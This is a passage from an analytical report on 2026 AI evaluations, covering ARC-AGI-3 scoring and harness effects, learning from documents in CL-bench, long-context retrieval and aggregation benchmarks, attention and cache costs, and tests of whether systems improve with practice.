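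The player must therefore find out by experiment what the controls do, guess the goal, and plan a way to reach it. The static puzzles required no experimenting because they supplied all the evidence at the start.

### How the efficiency score works

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting actions, which are the moves a player submits to the game. Reasoning steps, tool calls and retries inside the model do not count. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, which is reasonable if learning efficiency means how much interaction with the game a player needs. Action efficiency does not measure how much computation a model performs between moves.

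For each level, the scorers divide the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the model took, and square the result. If a person needs 10 actions, a model that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that needs 100 scores (10/100)² = 1%. Squaring increases the penalty for trial and error. An official run would end before 100 actions in this example, because ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human median to save money. A model that finished at that limit of 50 actions would score 4%, and one that had not finished by then would score nothing.

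A model that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level. (The paper's printed formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115%, as do later studies such as *VISTA* (2026).) Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A cap also stops fast play on early levels from making up for unfinished ones, so a model that completes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or about 67%. The total score is the average over all games.

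The human baseline has changed since launch and is now easier to match. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the launch rules of March 2026 used the second-best of ten first-time players and gave no bonus for beating that person. The paper's April revision uses the "upper-median" player among those who completed the level, for example the third of five, and introduces the 115% maximum. ARC Prize's September comparison describes the baseline as the median of the players who completed the level, which is practically the same as the April rule. Suppose five people complete a level in 8, 10, 14, 20 and 40 actions. The March baseline is 10 and the later one is 14, so a model that takes 14 actions scores 51% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

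Both medians leave out the people who never finished the level. When ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, not that a typical person completes them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, puts human scores above 90% but gives no source. The lower figure fits the scoring rules better, since an unfinished level scores zero and squaring increases the penalty for extra moves.

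### From below 1% to 99.9% in six months

The best score by a leading model at launch was 0.37% in the first version of the results and 0.50% in the April revision. All scores in this table come from the 55 private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models.

| 2026 | Model | What the model carried from turn to turn | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Its visible replies | 0.37% |
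| April | Claude Opus 4.6 (max effort) | Its visible replies | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Its visible replies | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (max effort) | Its visible replies | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Its visible replies | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (max effort) | Notes it chose to keep | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | Hidden reasoning state and compacted history | 99.9% |

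The early failures were mostly failures to understand the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning records. The models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. They also mistook new games for familiar ones. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The error did no harm there, but the model kept the same belief on the second level, which required pushing shapes into place, and never recovered.

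GPT-5.6 Sol had a different weakness. According to ARC Prize, as relayed by Alberto, it almost always worked out a game's mechanics but lost later, when it had to combine them into a long plan. Part of this trouble came from the official harness. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to reinterpret the game each turn from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

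Chollet accepted much of this criticism. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he says that general settings available to every customer are fair, but software built for the benchmark is not. ARC Prize now reports two results for a model where it can. Its Standard harness treats all companies' models alike and carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing context. For Astra, these features compact long histories and preserve a reasoning state, which ARC Prize cannot read, between requests.

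ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results and costs for every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
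| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With notes alone, the scores span 45 points and depend heavily on reasoning effort, although "none" oddly beats "low". With the preserved state, they span about 3 points. The scores therefore depended far more on what the model kept between turns than on how long it reasoned at each turn. More effort also lowered the total cost in the Provider Adapter runs, presumably because a model that plans better needs fewer turns.

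OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark with 99.9%, but this is true only of the second setup. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed with the Standard harness. For measuring how fast a system learns within a session, however, the preserved state is closer to the conditions of the human testers, who did not forget their reasoning after every key press. The Standard result is still useful as a narrower measure of how well a model can select the information it will need on its next turn.

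In the Provider Adapter run at max effort, which scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. (The 99.9% score came from the run at high effort.) Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games the systems could solve. It now describes a nearly binary pattern, in which models either work out the mechanics and play about as efficiently as people, or make no progress.

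*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) found the same pattern in SARBLOH, an agent that writes search programs in Python. In one run on the public games, it cleared 143 of 183 levels and matched or beat the human baseline on 66% of those. But its total score was only 59.4%, largely because it left 40 levels unfinished. The study concludes that perception limits performance on these games more than planning does. ARC Prize had concluded the opposite about GPT-5.6 Sol, so the bottleneck seems to vary between systems.

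The comparison with people is imperfect because the human testers had little reason to think for long before trying a key. They received $5 for every game they completed, however many moves they made, and had a soft limit of 20 minutes a game. A model can reason at length between moves without losing points, so some of its advantage may reflect longer reasoning more than faster learning. The run that scored 99.9% also cost far more, averaging about $342 a game over 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus the $5 for each game completed.

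OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize published verified results for it on 17 November 2026, according to the reference list of *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). On the private games with a preserved state, Astra had already scored within a tenth of a point of the maximum, so further progress could show up only in the Standard score or the cost.

### Hand-built help and general settings

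ARC Prize was wary of harnesses because of an earlier experiment. A team at Duke University built one that let Claude Opus 4.6 run Python code to search its past moves. On a variant of the game TR87, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize concluded that engineered harnesses do well on games their builders have seen and fail on others. The Decoder's launch report describes TR87 as a known game and BP35 as an unfamiliar one.

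The details support this reading less clearly than the summary does. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper names three games that the researchers used when building their harnesses, and neither TR87 nor BP35 is among them. If that list is complete, the Duke harness worked on one new game and failed on another. The model could certainly read the grids and submit moves correctly, since it could not otherwise have scored 97.1% on any game.

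Later results make it harder to attribute success mainly to the people who build harnesses. *PRO-LONG* (2026) gives a coding agent little more than a searchable log of everything that has happened in the game. With it, the same Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% across ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 97.4% when the researchers counted the better of two attempts. These are the researchers' own figures, not official ARC Prize scores. The preserved state that raised Astra's score to 99.9% contained no human-written strategy for the games either. Both methods gave the model access to information it had already obtained by playing, but it still had to work out the rules itself.

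### A new kind of reasoning?

Astra's notes were the most unusual part of its performance. For each game it invented a compact notation to record where things were, how they interacted and what it planned to do next. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for moving two mechanisms that it identified by colour number. In another, a single line recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. When ARC Prize tested Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, where it could run code, Astra built small software libraries for individual games. For a maze with guards, it began with a route finder, then added combat rules and a model of the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

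Each notation described a game the model had never played, but its ingredients were not new. Coordinates, variables and ordered lists of commands are common in the programming and mathematics that models train on, and Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra in July. Calling this a new class of reasoning would be an exaggeration. Astra used familiar tools to build an accurate description of an unfamiliar system from its own experiments, and then planned with it. That is still strong evidence against the view that language models can only retrieve solutions they have seen.

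The games suit this method particularly well. Their rules never change, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and every level has a definite goal, so a few lines of symbols can describe a game completely. By contrast, a new employee working out which of a manager's instructions are negotiable faces rules with unstated exceptions and gets no signal that they have succeeded. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games lack the real world's complexity and open-endedness, and says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI".

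Astra may also have practised on similar games. OpenAI released it more than five months after the format became public, which was ample time to generate imitations. As a precaution, ARC Prize made the private games different from the public ones. It also checked whether any two games were probably too alike, by testing whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. These checks make it unlikely that a model could succeed by memorising solutions, but they can't rule out training that teaches good habits for this kind of game, such as testing every key once and watching for counters.

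The best evidence on this point concerns Claude Opus 5. The Decoder reports that it scored 43.4 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, statistically level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of the same genre. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be isolated, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite trailing far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader gains, though much smaller ones than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested.

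A model that states the rules before its first move already knew them, so it learned nothing in that session. Its perfect efficiency would count for little under Chollet's formula. People bring prior knowledge too, and many of ARC Prize's testers had presumably played video games for years. The action score doesn't measure prior knowledge for either side. Astra's result therefore shows that a current model, with everything it already knows, needs no more contact with a game of this kind than a person does. It is less certain how far the result extends to other kinds of task.

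Some evidence comes from outside games. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that Astra could control robots in standard manipulation tests without training for those tasks. It completed one task with a stove and a moka pot under seven kinds of disturbance, including changes of lighting, camera angle and wording. But coping with a disturbance is not the same as learning a new skill, and these cases were chosen to illustrate the model's strengths.

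### Learning new knowledge from a text

Most people at work learn more by reading a manual and following it than by pressing unknown buttons. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn this way, using 500 documents and 1,899 tasks. (Continual Learning Bench, a later test, measures improvement over a series of tasks.) Experts wrote the documents so that models could not already know their contents. Some describe the laws of an invented country or a new programming language, some alter real facts, and others cover obscure specialist material. One leading model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the documents, which confirms that success depends on them.

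An answer counts as correct only if it satisfies every yes-or-no criterion for the task, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. In one example from the paper, which uses a drone company's software manual, a user demands an urgent delivery of hazardous material and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro noticed this and refused to use the command, but the alternative it wrote left out a compulsory request for airspace and the drone's number and destination. It scored zero because it met only two of the four criteria.

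This rule makes scores look worse than the underlying performance. If a model had a 92% chance of meeting each of 17 criteria, independently of the others, it would solve only 0.92¹⁷, or about 24%, of its tasks. Real errors are not independent, so the calculation only illustrates how the rule works. *ContextGuard* (2026) notes that a model can get the main line of reasoning right and still fail because it misses a few scattered requirements. The strictness makes practical sense, since a delivery plan without permission to fly is useless however good the rest is. But the score doesn't separate failure to learn from failure to be thorough. Format errors appeared in 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers, often alongside other mistakes.

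GPT-5.1 had the best result in the paper, scoring 23.7% at high reasoning effort, only slightly above the 21.2% it scored with less reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 followed with 21.1%, and the average over ten models was 17.2%. The newer GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5.1, at 18.1%. In July 2026, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve existing methods for organising the work better and found limited gains over giving the model the whole text.

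The scores date from February 2026 and come from models older than those that transformed the ARC-AGI-3 results, so critics can't use them to show what Astra or its successors are unable to learn. Dou and colleagues regard the successes as a sign of an emerging ability, because solving even one of these tasks requires the model to apply knowledge that it first encountered in its prompt.

The models were worse at discovering rules than at applying them. They solved an average of 11.8% of the tasks that required them to infer laws from experimental data or work within a simulated environment, about six percentage points less than on tasks where the document stated the rules. ARC-AGI-3 also requires players to discover rules, but it lets them choose their own experiments and see the results. CL-bench presents the evidence all at once, so a model that misreads it gets no unexpected result that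 could reveal the mistake.

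## What happens to reasoning when the input gets very long?

A model can learn from a manual only if it can use the whole manual. A context window of a million tokens means only that the software will accept that much text, and the model may still be unable to use all of it.

A model's accepted length is the size of its context window. Its search length is the amount of text in which it can still find a stated fact, such as the total on one invoice among 4,000. Its reasoning length is the amount of text over which it can combine many scattered parts, for example to work out which of those invoices a supplier has billed twice. Companies advertise the accepted length, but the argument about AGI mostly concerns the reasoning length, which is often much shorter. The reasoning length also varies with the task and with how many errors the user will tolerate. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues,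 2026), a test of 26 models, draws a similar distinction between how much text a model accepts, what it can do with the text, and how fast its performance falls as the text grows.

### Why longer inputs are harder

Long inputs are difficult partly because they require so much computation. Attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so a text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. One head in one layer makes about 5 billion comparisons for 100,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million, so ten times as much text requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

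The key-value cache grows only in proportion to length:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

For Llama-3-70B (80 layers, 8 heads, head size 128, 2 bytes), that comes to the 328 gigabytes per million tokens mentioned earlier, or about 0.33 megabytes per token. The chips must also reread the cache for every token they generate, so a long prompt slows down writing the answer as well as processing the prompt.

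Long inputs take a lot of computation and memory, and a model that has processed the whole text can still give a wrong answer. One reason is that attention has to pick out the relevant tokens from more and more irrelevant ones. Suppose the token the model needs has a match score 10 points above that of every other token. The softmax function then gives it e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of any other token. Among 1,000 others it receives 96% of the attention, but among a million it receives only 2%. Real models have many attention heads and can learn to produce larger margins, so the decline is not this mechanical. However, real documents also contain distractors that resemble the target, such as an invoice from the same supplier for nearly the same amount, which will get almost as high a match score as the right one.

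Very long inputs also make it harder for models to handle token positions. Attention on its own ignores word order, so most current models rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's place in the text. The match score between a query and a key then reflects how far apart their tokens are. A model trained only on texts of 32,000 tokens has had no training on the combinations of angles that arise when two tokens are 500,000 apart. Developers can rescale the angles so that long distances resemble those in the original training texts, and then train the model briefly on longer texts, but rescaling makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart.

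That extra training requires suitable examples, which are scarce. Few documents run to a million tokens, and in those that do, the preceding page is usually enough to predict the next word. A model therefore gets little practice at connecting page 3 with page 2,000 unless developers build examples that require it. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel quotes Dario Amodei as saying that performance may degrade when a company trains a model at a short context length and serves it at a long one. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't automatically carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

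A long input can also make a model reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave models the same maths problems with and without long additional text. With the extra text, the models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on average. Their scores on a set of olympiad-style problems fell by between 9% (gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking) and 15% (Gemini 3 Flash Preview). The problems were no harder, so at least some long-context errors may come from habits that training could correct rather than from a limit of attention.

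### Finding a fact

In July 2023, *Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues, showed that models at the time used evidence near the beginning or end of a prompt better than evidence in the middle. That November, Greg Kamradt, now of ARC Prize, published the popular "needle in a haystack" test, which hides one odd sentence in a long text and asks the model about it. In 2024 the benchmark RULER added harder tasks, such as following a chain of references and finding the most common words in a long list. All three are now of little use for judging the best models. Huang and colleagues replaced RULER's counting tasks because leading models already scored near the maximum on them.

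Some models still have trouble using information in the middle of a prompt, however. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested the open models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, and Jev, a model that only chooses among fixed answers. In October 2026, all three did worst when the supporting sentence was near the middle of the prompt. These prompts contained only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, a small fraction of what current models accept.

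Needle tests are easier when the question repeats words from the hidden sentence, since attention can match them directly. The 2025 benchmark NoLiMa removes this overlap. For example, a document might mention that Marta has a flat beside the Colosseum, and the question would ask who has a home in Rome. *General Decision Models* used a multiple-choice version and found that the accuracy of all three models fell as the input grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Chroma, a database company, popularised the term "context rot" in July 2025 with a study of 18 models. The models became less reliable as the input grew, even when the task stayed simple.

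OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) makes the distractors almost identical to the target. The prompt is a long invented conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, for instance for a poem about a certain animal. The model must reproduce one particular reply, such as the second poem. In the hardest version there are eight such needles. Scores on this version rose quickly during 2026:

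| Published | Model | 256K–512K tokens | Up to 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | – | 24.5% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |

The March figures come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey on a personal website, and the September figures come from OpenAI. They are not strictly comparable. The GPT results in the last column cover prompts of between 512,000 and a million tokens, while the others are for a million. R&D World, a trade magazine, gives Gemini 3 Pro 26.3% and notes that Anthropic reported the 76% itself. OpenAI also reported its own scores, and each is the best result at any level of reasoning effort. But these differences are too small to explain the improvement. The criticism that models lose track of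 facts in very long prompts therefore fits the models of early 2026 better than it fits Astra.

OpenAI's GraphWalks tests whether a model can follow links between facts. The prompt lists the connections in a large network whose points have meaningless names. In one version, the model names every point that links directly to a given point. The other version asks for all the points a certain number of steps away, so a mistake at one step can spoil those after it. The F1 score combines how many of the model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it found. Anthropic published these results in June 2026, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5:

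| Model | Direct links, 256K | Direct links, 1M | Several steps, 256K | Several steps, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.9 | 95.5 | 85.7 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

For the two Mythos models, longer input lowered scores much more when the task required several steps. Mythos 5 lost about 2 points on direct links but nearly 12 on the longer chains. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost about the same amount on both tasks, which suggests that at a million tokens they were already missing individual connections. Anthropic took GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI's announcement and corrected an ambiguity in the scoring for its own models, so the gap between the companies' models is less certain than the decline within each row. Customers can't reproduce the results in the 1M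 columns because those problems slightly exceed the limit of Anthropic's public service.

### Combining many facts

Most of the prompt in MRCR and GraphWalks is irrelevant to the answer, but many real questions depend on most of the input. For example, to tell a manager whether complaints about deliveries became more common after March, the model has to judge every message and then count the complaints. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this kind of work.

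Half of the test consists of synthetic prompts. Each contains a long list of short texts, such as reviews or text messages, with dates and user numbers. The model has to classify the texts silently and answer questions about the whole list, such as which category is most frequent, how many examples of a category certain users wrote, or whether a category's share rose after a given date. Each text is easy to classify, since Bertsch and colleagues removed any that two fairly weak models both got wrong. A numerical answer earns partial credit of 0.75 to the power of the error, so a count that is off by four scores 32%.

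The other half uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, with questions about dice rolls and spells. The correct answers come from statistics that fans compiled by hand. These transcripts are harder to divide into separate items because players go off topic, return to an event an hour later, or change what happened.

On the synthetic questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90.9 at 8,000 tokens to 62.4 at 128,000, and GPT-5's fell from 85.6 to 46.4. Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens, although that length is well within the input limits of all the leading ones. Bertsch and colleagues then labelled every text with its correct category, so that the models only had to find the relevant items and count them. Scores rose by between 0.8 and 10.9 points, depending on the model. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in finding and counting the relevant items rather than in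 classifying the texts.

Some failures had more to do with how the models approached the work. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro returned no answer to 45% of the synthetic questions because it used up its output allowance while reasoning. GPT-5.2 often responded that the task was impossible. It attempted only 32% of the questions at that length and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% of the total. GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% of the total. GPT-5.2 did worse even though it is newer and had excelled at MRCR, so a good score on a search test evidently doesn't guarantee good aggregation.

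A person would also struggle to answer from memory after one reading, and would make a tally instead. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that a program could do the same on the synthetic half by having a model label one item at a time and then counting the labels. Their scores measure what a model achieves in a single pass with its own reasoning, but a system that can write code or read a long text recursively isn't limited to a single pass.

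Later tests also found that long inputs hurt performance more when the task is harder. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on synthetic prompts of 128,000 tokens and on adapted documents of up to 365,000 tokens. The models did well on several of the basic tasks, but the paper reports that performance "uniformly crashes" as tasks become harder. The study normally limited each answer to 16,000 tokens, so the models may again have failed some tasks because they ran out of room to reason.

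Performance declines more moderately when models answer questions about ordinary documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. Only one model showed no loss. Most of the others invented answers more often about things that the documents never mention. GLM 4.5 Air did so in 3.4% of cases at 32,000 tokens and 12.4% at 128,000. An invented answer is worse for a user than a refusal because it looks the same as a real one.

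Huang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing models at eight input lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. The tests cover three basic operations, which are retrieval (MRCR), aggregation (the synthetic half of Oolong) and multi-step reasoning (GraphWalks), and practical tasks such as answering questions about documents, learning from examples, understanding code and remembering conversations. Each score is an average over the whole range of lengths, weighted toward the longer ones. In the results up to a million tokens, lengths between 512,000 and a million get about half the weight.

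| Model (2026) | Basic operations, up to 128K | Basic operations, up to 1M | Practical tasks, up to 128K | Practical tasks, up to 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.4 | 66.3 | 75.0 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 | 65.7 | 56.3 |

The decline varied widely across tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score fell from 85.0 to 49.7 when the range grew to a million tokens, but it still scored 98.3 on using a long list of labelled examples to classify a new item. Code scores also tended to fall less than retrieval scores. A single figure for how much input a model can actually use would therefore be misleading.

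Some of the steepest falls in the study are partly artificial, because the test software cut out the middle of any prompt that was too long for a model's window, so the model never received part of the evidence. GPT-5.2 dropped from fourth place at 128,000 tokens to eighth at a million, but *Long Context Benchmarks* gives its window as 256,000 tokens. Because it couldn't accept the full prompt, its result at a million tokens reveals little about how it reasons over long texts.

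These scores date from May 2026 or earlier. OpenAI's announcement of Astra gives long-context results only for MRCR, which Astra nearly saturates. Those results are good evidence that Astra can search a million tokens, but Oolong showed with GPT-5.2 that a model can do well on MRCR and still aggregate information poorly. It would therefore be unsafe to assume either that Astra aggregates well or that it has the same weaknesses as GPT-5.

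### Sparse attention and recurrent states

Developers have two main ways to make long inputs cheaper, and both involve giving up some access to earlier tokens.

With sparse attention, the model attends to a selection of earlier tokens instead of all of them. In DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, a small component that takes little compute scores the earlier tokens, and full attention then covers only the 2,048 with the highest scores. At a million tokens, this reduces the main attention computation for each new token by a factor of almost 500. It saves much less memory, because the keys and values of all earlier tokens have to stay available in case they are selected later. The scoring component may also miss a token whose importance isn't obvious. That should matter little when a question depends on one clause of a contract, but more when it depends on every line of a list.

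A recurrent design avoids the growing cache. Each head keeps a fixed-size table of numbers and updates it with every token. In a simple version, the table S changes to S + kvᵀ, where k and v are the new token's key and value, and the model reads the table by multiplying it by a query. If Llama-3-70B used one 128 by 128 table in place of each key-value head's cache, the tables would take up 80 × 8 × 128 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 21 megabytes. The ordinary cache reaches that size after 64 tokens, while the tables would still be that size after a million.

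The fixed-size memory that makes this saving possible also limits exact recall. A table with 128 rows can keep at most 128 keys fully separate. With more keys, they overlap, and reading one value brings in traces of others. Newer designs learn what to erase and what to protect, but no fixed amount of memory can preserve an unlimited number of arbitrary invoice numbers. A recurrent state is better suited to information that the model can summarise, such as the topic of a conversation or a running total.

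Many developers therefore combine the two kinds of layer. Kimi-Linear, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses recurrent layers for about three-quarters of the network and full attention for the rest, which cuts the cache by roughly the same proportion. Huang and colleagues scored it at 63.5 for basic operations up to 128,000 tokens, compared with 50.2 for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model with full attention throughout. But on a separate set of realistic long-document questions, Kimi-Linear scored 29.4, the lowest of all 26 models. The two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the design, but it does show that a mostly recurrent network can be good at retrieval if it keeps some full attention.

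DeepSeek provides a closer comparison, because V3.1 uses full attention and the later V3.2 uses sparse attention. Without extended reasoning, V3.1 scored 50.3 and V3.2 scored 51.7 on basic operations with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, a difference within the margin of error. V3.2 did about 4 points worse on practical tasks. DeepSeek also changed the training between the two versions, so sparse attention may not be the cause of the drop. Either way, the drop is small compared with the computation saved.

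### Could six months at work fit in a context window?

In his article on learning at work, Patel argues against the optimists' case that a model might not need to change its weights to learn a job if it could keep everything it had experienced in its context. Employers often say that new staff become productive only after six months, and on this view, perhaps those six months could go into the context window.

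Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. At 20,000 tokens an hour, that is roughly 20 million tokens, or about 11 million words. This rate is about 185 words a minute, a little faster than continuous speech, so it is a high estimate for meetings and documents. But it leaves out almost everything an employee sees, and Patel notes that video fills a context window far faster than text does.

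| | 1 million tokens | 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cache at 0.33 MB per token (Llama-3-70B) | 328 gigabytes | 6.6 terabytes |
| Cache at 0.07 MB per token (DeepSeek-V2) | 69 gigabytes | 1.4 terabytes |
| Comparisons per attention head in each layer | 500 billion | 200 trillion |
| Input price at $10 per million tokens (GPT-6 Astra) | $10 | $200 |

Twenty million tokens is 20 times the largest window that Anthropic offered in late 2026. With Llama-3-70B's design, the key-value cache would take up 47 times as much memory as the model's weights, and each employee's digital colleague would need its own cache. Attention would require 400 times as much computation as it does for a million tokens. A provider could save the cache and add each day's material to it, so the model wouldn't have to reprocess the whole history for every question. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price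 for reading saved text. Even so, each request with six months of history would cost $20 for the input alone.

The idea is still possible. A window 20 times larger would take between four and five doublings, and a design that combined a compact cache with mostly recurrent layers could reduce the memory to a few hundred gigabytes. Patel acknowledges "tons of architectural innovations" in this area, but he argues that a cache that keeps growing as the model learns from more users is "just not scalable".

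AI agents can also use tokens much faster than an office worker does. ProgramBench asks a model to rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy that the model cannot read directly. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, each task consists of five episodes of up to a million tokens each. Four tasks could use the entire six-month allowance.

Even if the whole history fitted in the context, the model would still have to use it well. The evidence on learning from examples is mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 98.3 shows that very long lists of labelled examples can remain useful. *LEAPS* (2026) compared several open models at lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Recall stayed fairly steady as the input grew, while the ability to track a changing situation declined smoothly. Strong models at first used the additional data to get better at learning a pattern, but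 they got worse as the input grew further.

A real work history is also much messier than a list of labelled examples, because it contains abandoned plans, superseded instructions and the model's own mistakes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, describes research on long software projects in which performance fell faster and faster as the conversation grew. The agents reread files, repeated commands that had failed, and wrote redundant summaries that added to the clutter. The review concludes that researchers increasingly see the management of context, more than its length, as the main constraint on long tasks.

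Anthropic's practice is consistent with that. When it tested Opus 5 on difficult web research, it started compaction at 200,000 tokens, although the model had a window of a million. On ProgramBench, the model began each episode with an empty context and the code written so far. The software passed 83% of the hidden tests after the first episode and 93% after the fifth. The model could continue a job of several million tokens without remembering every step, because the unfinished program preserved the useful results.

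### How much do people remember word for word?

Employees retain mostly the gist of their first six months: which customers pay late, whom to ask about the old database, what the manager means by "urgent". None could recite the 11 million words from that period, or even one meeting from the second week. A model with a million tokens in its context already far exceeds almost any human at exact recall.

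Patel bases part of his argument on this difference. He thinks that compressing what they learn helps people generalise, because it forces them to keep the pattern and discard the particulars. He also claims that people have no separation between a permanent network and a temporary store like the cache. This claim is too strong, because Henry Molaison's amnesia, which spared most of his older knowledge, suggests that the brain has a partly separate system for recent experience. But people can draw on decades of experience without this system keeping a complete transcript.

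If human ability is the standard, AGI doesn't require an arbitrarily long context. Thirty years of waking life at 20,000 tokens an hour would come to about 3.5 billion tokens, and no one can hold all of that in mind at once. People instead use the effects of those years when they face a new problem. A model with a modest context window could do something similar if it saved what mattered in notes or in changes to its weights.

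Long contexts are still useful because people can't always tell in advance what will matter. A supplier's odd remark in March may seem trivial until a dispute in August. It would have been reasonable to drop the remark when compressing the context, but the evidence would then be lost. People have the same problem and deal with it by keeping emails, contracts and minutes, which they search when they need the exact words. The fair comparison is therefore with an employee who has access to the files. That employee doesn't need to have memorised the remark, but does need to remember that the supplier said something strange in the spring to know that it's worth searching for.

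## Do AI systems improve with practice?

An employee who handles supplier invoices should be faster and make fewer mistakes after six months than in the first week. Most tests of AI systems can't detect this kind of improvement, because they erase the system's experience between tasks. Several tests published in 2026 let the experience accumulate and check whether later work improves.

### Why a high score does not show learning

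In the conference talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) warns that a model can score well without learning from experience. Suppose one system answers 80% of questions about a company's database correctly, both on its first day and a month later, while another goes from 40% to 55%. The first would give the company more correct answers, but only the second shows any sign of learning. Even a rising score doesn't prove that a system has learned, since the later questions may be easier.

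One solution is to test the same system on the same questions twice, once letting it keep its experience from earlier questions and once making it start afresh on each question. The gain is the score with experience minus the score without it. The difficulty of the questions affects both scores, so the difference isolates what the experience contributed.

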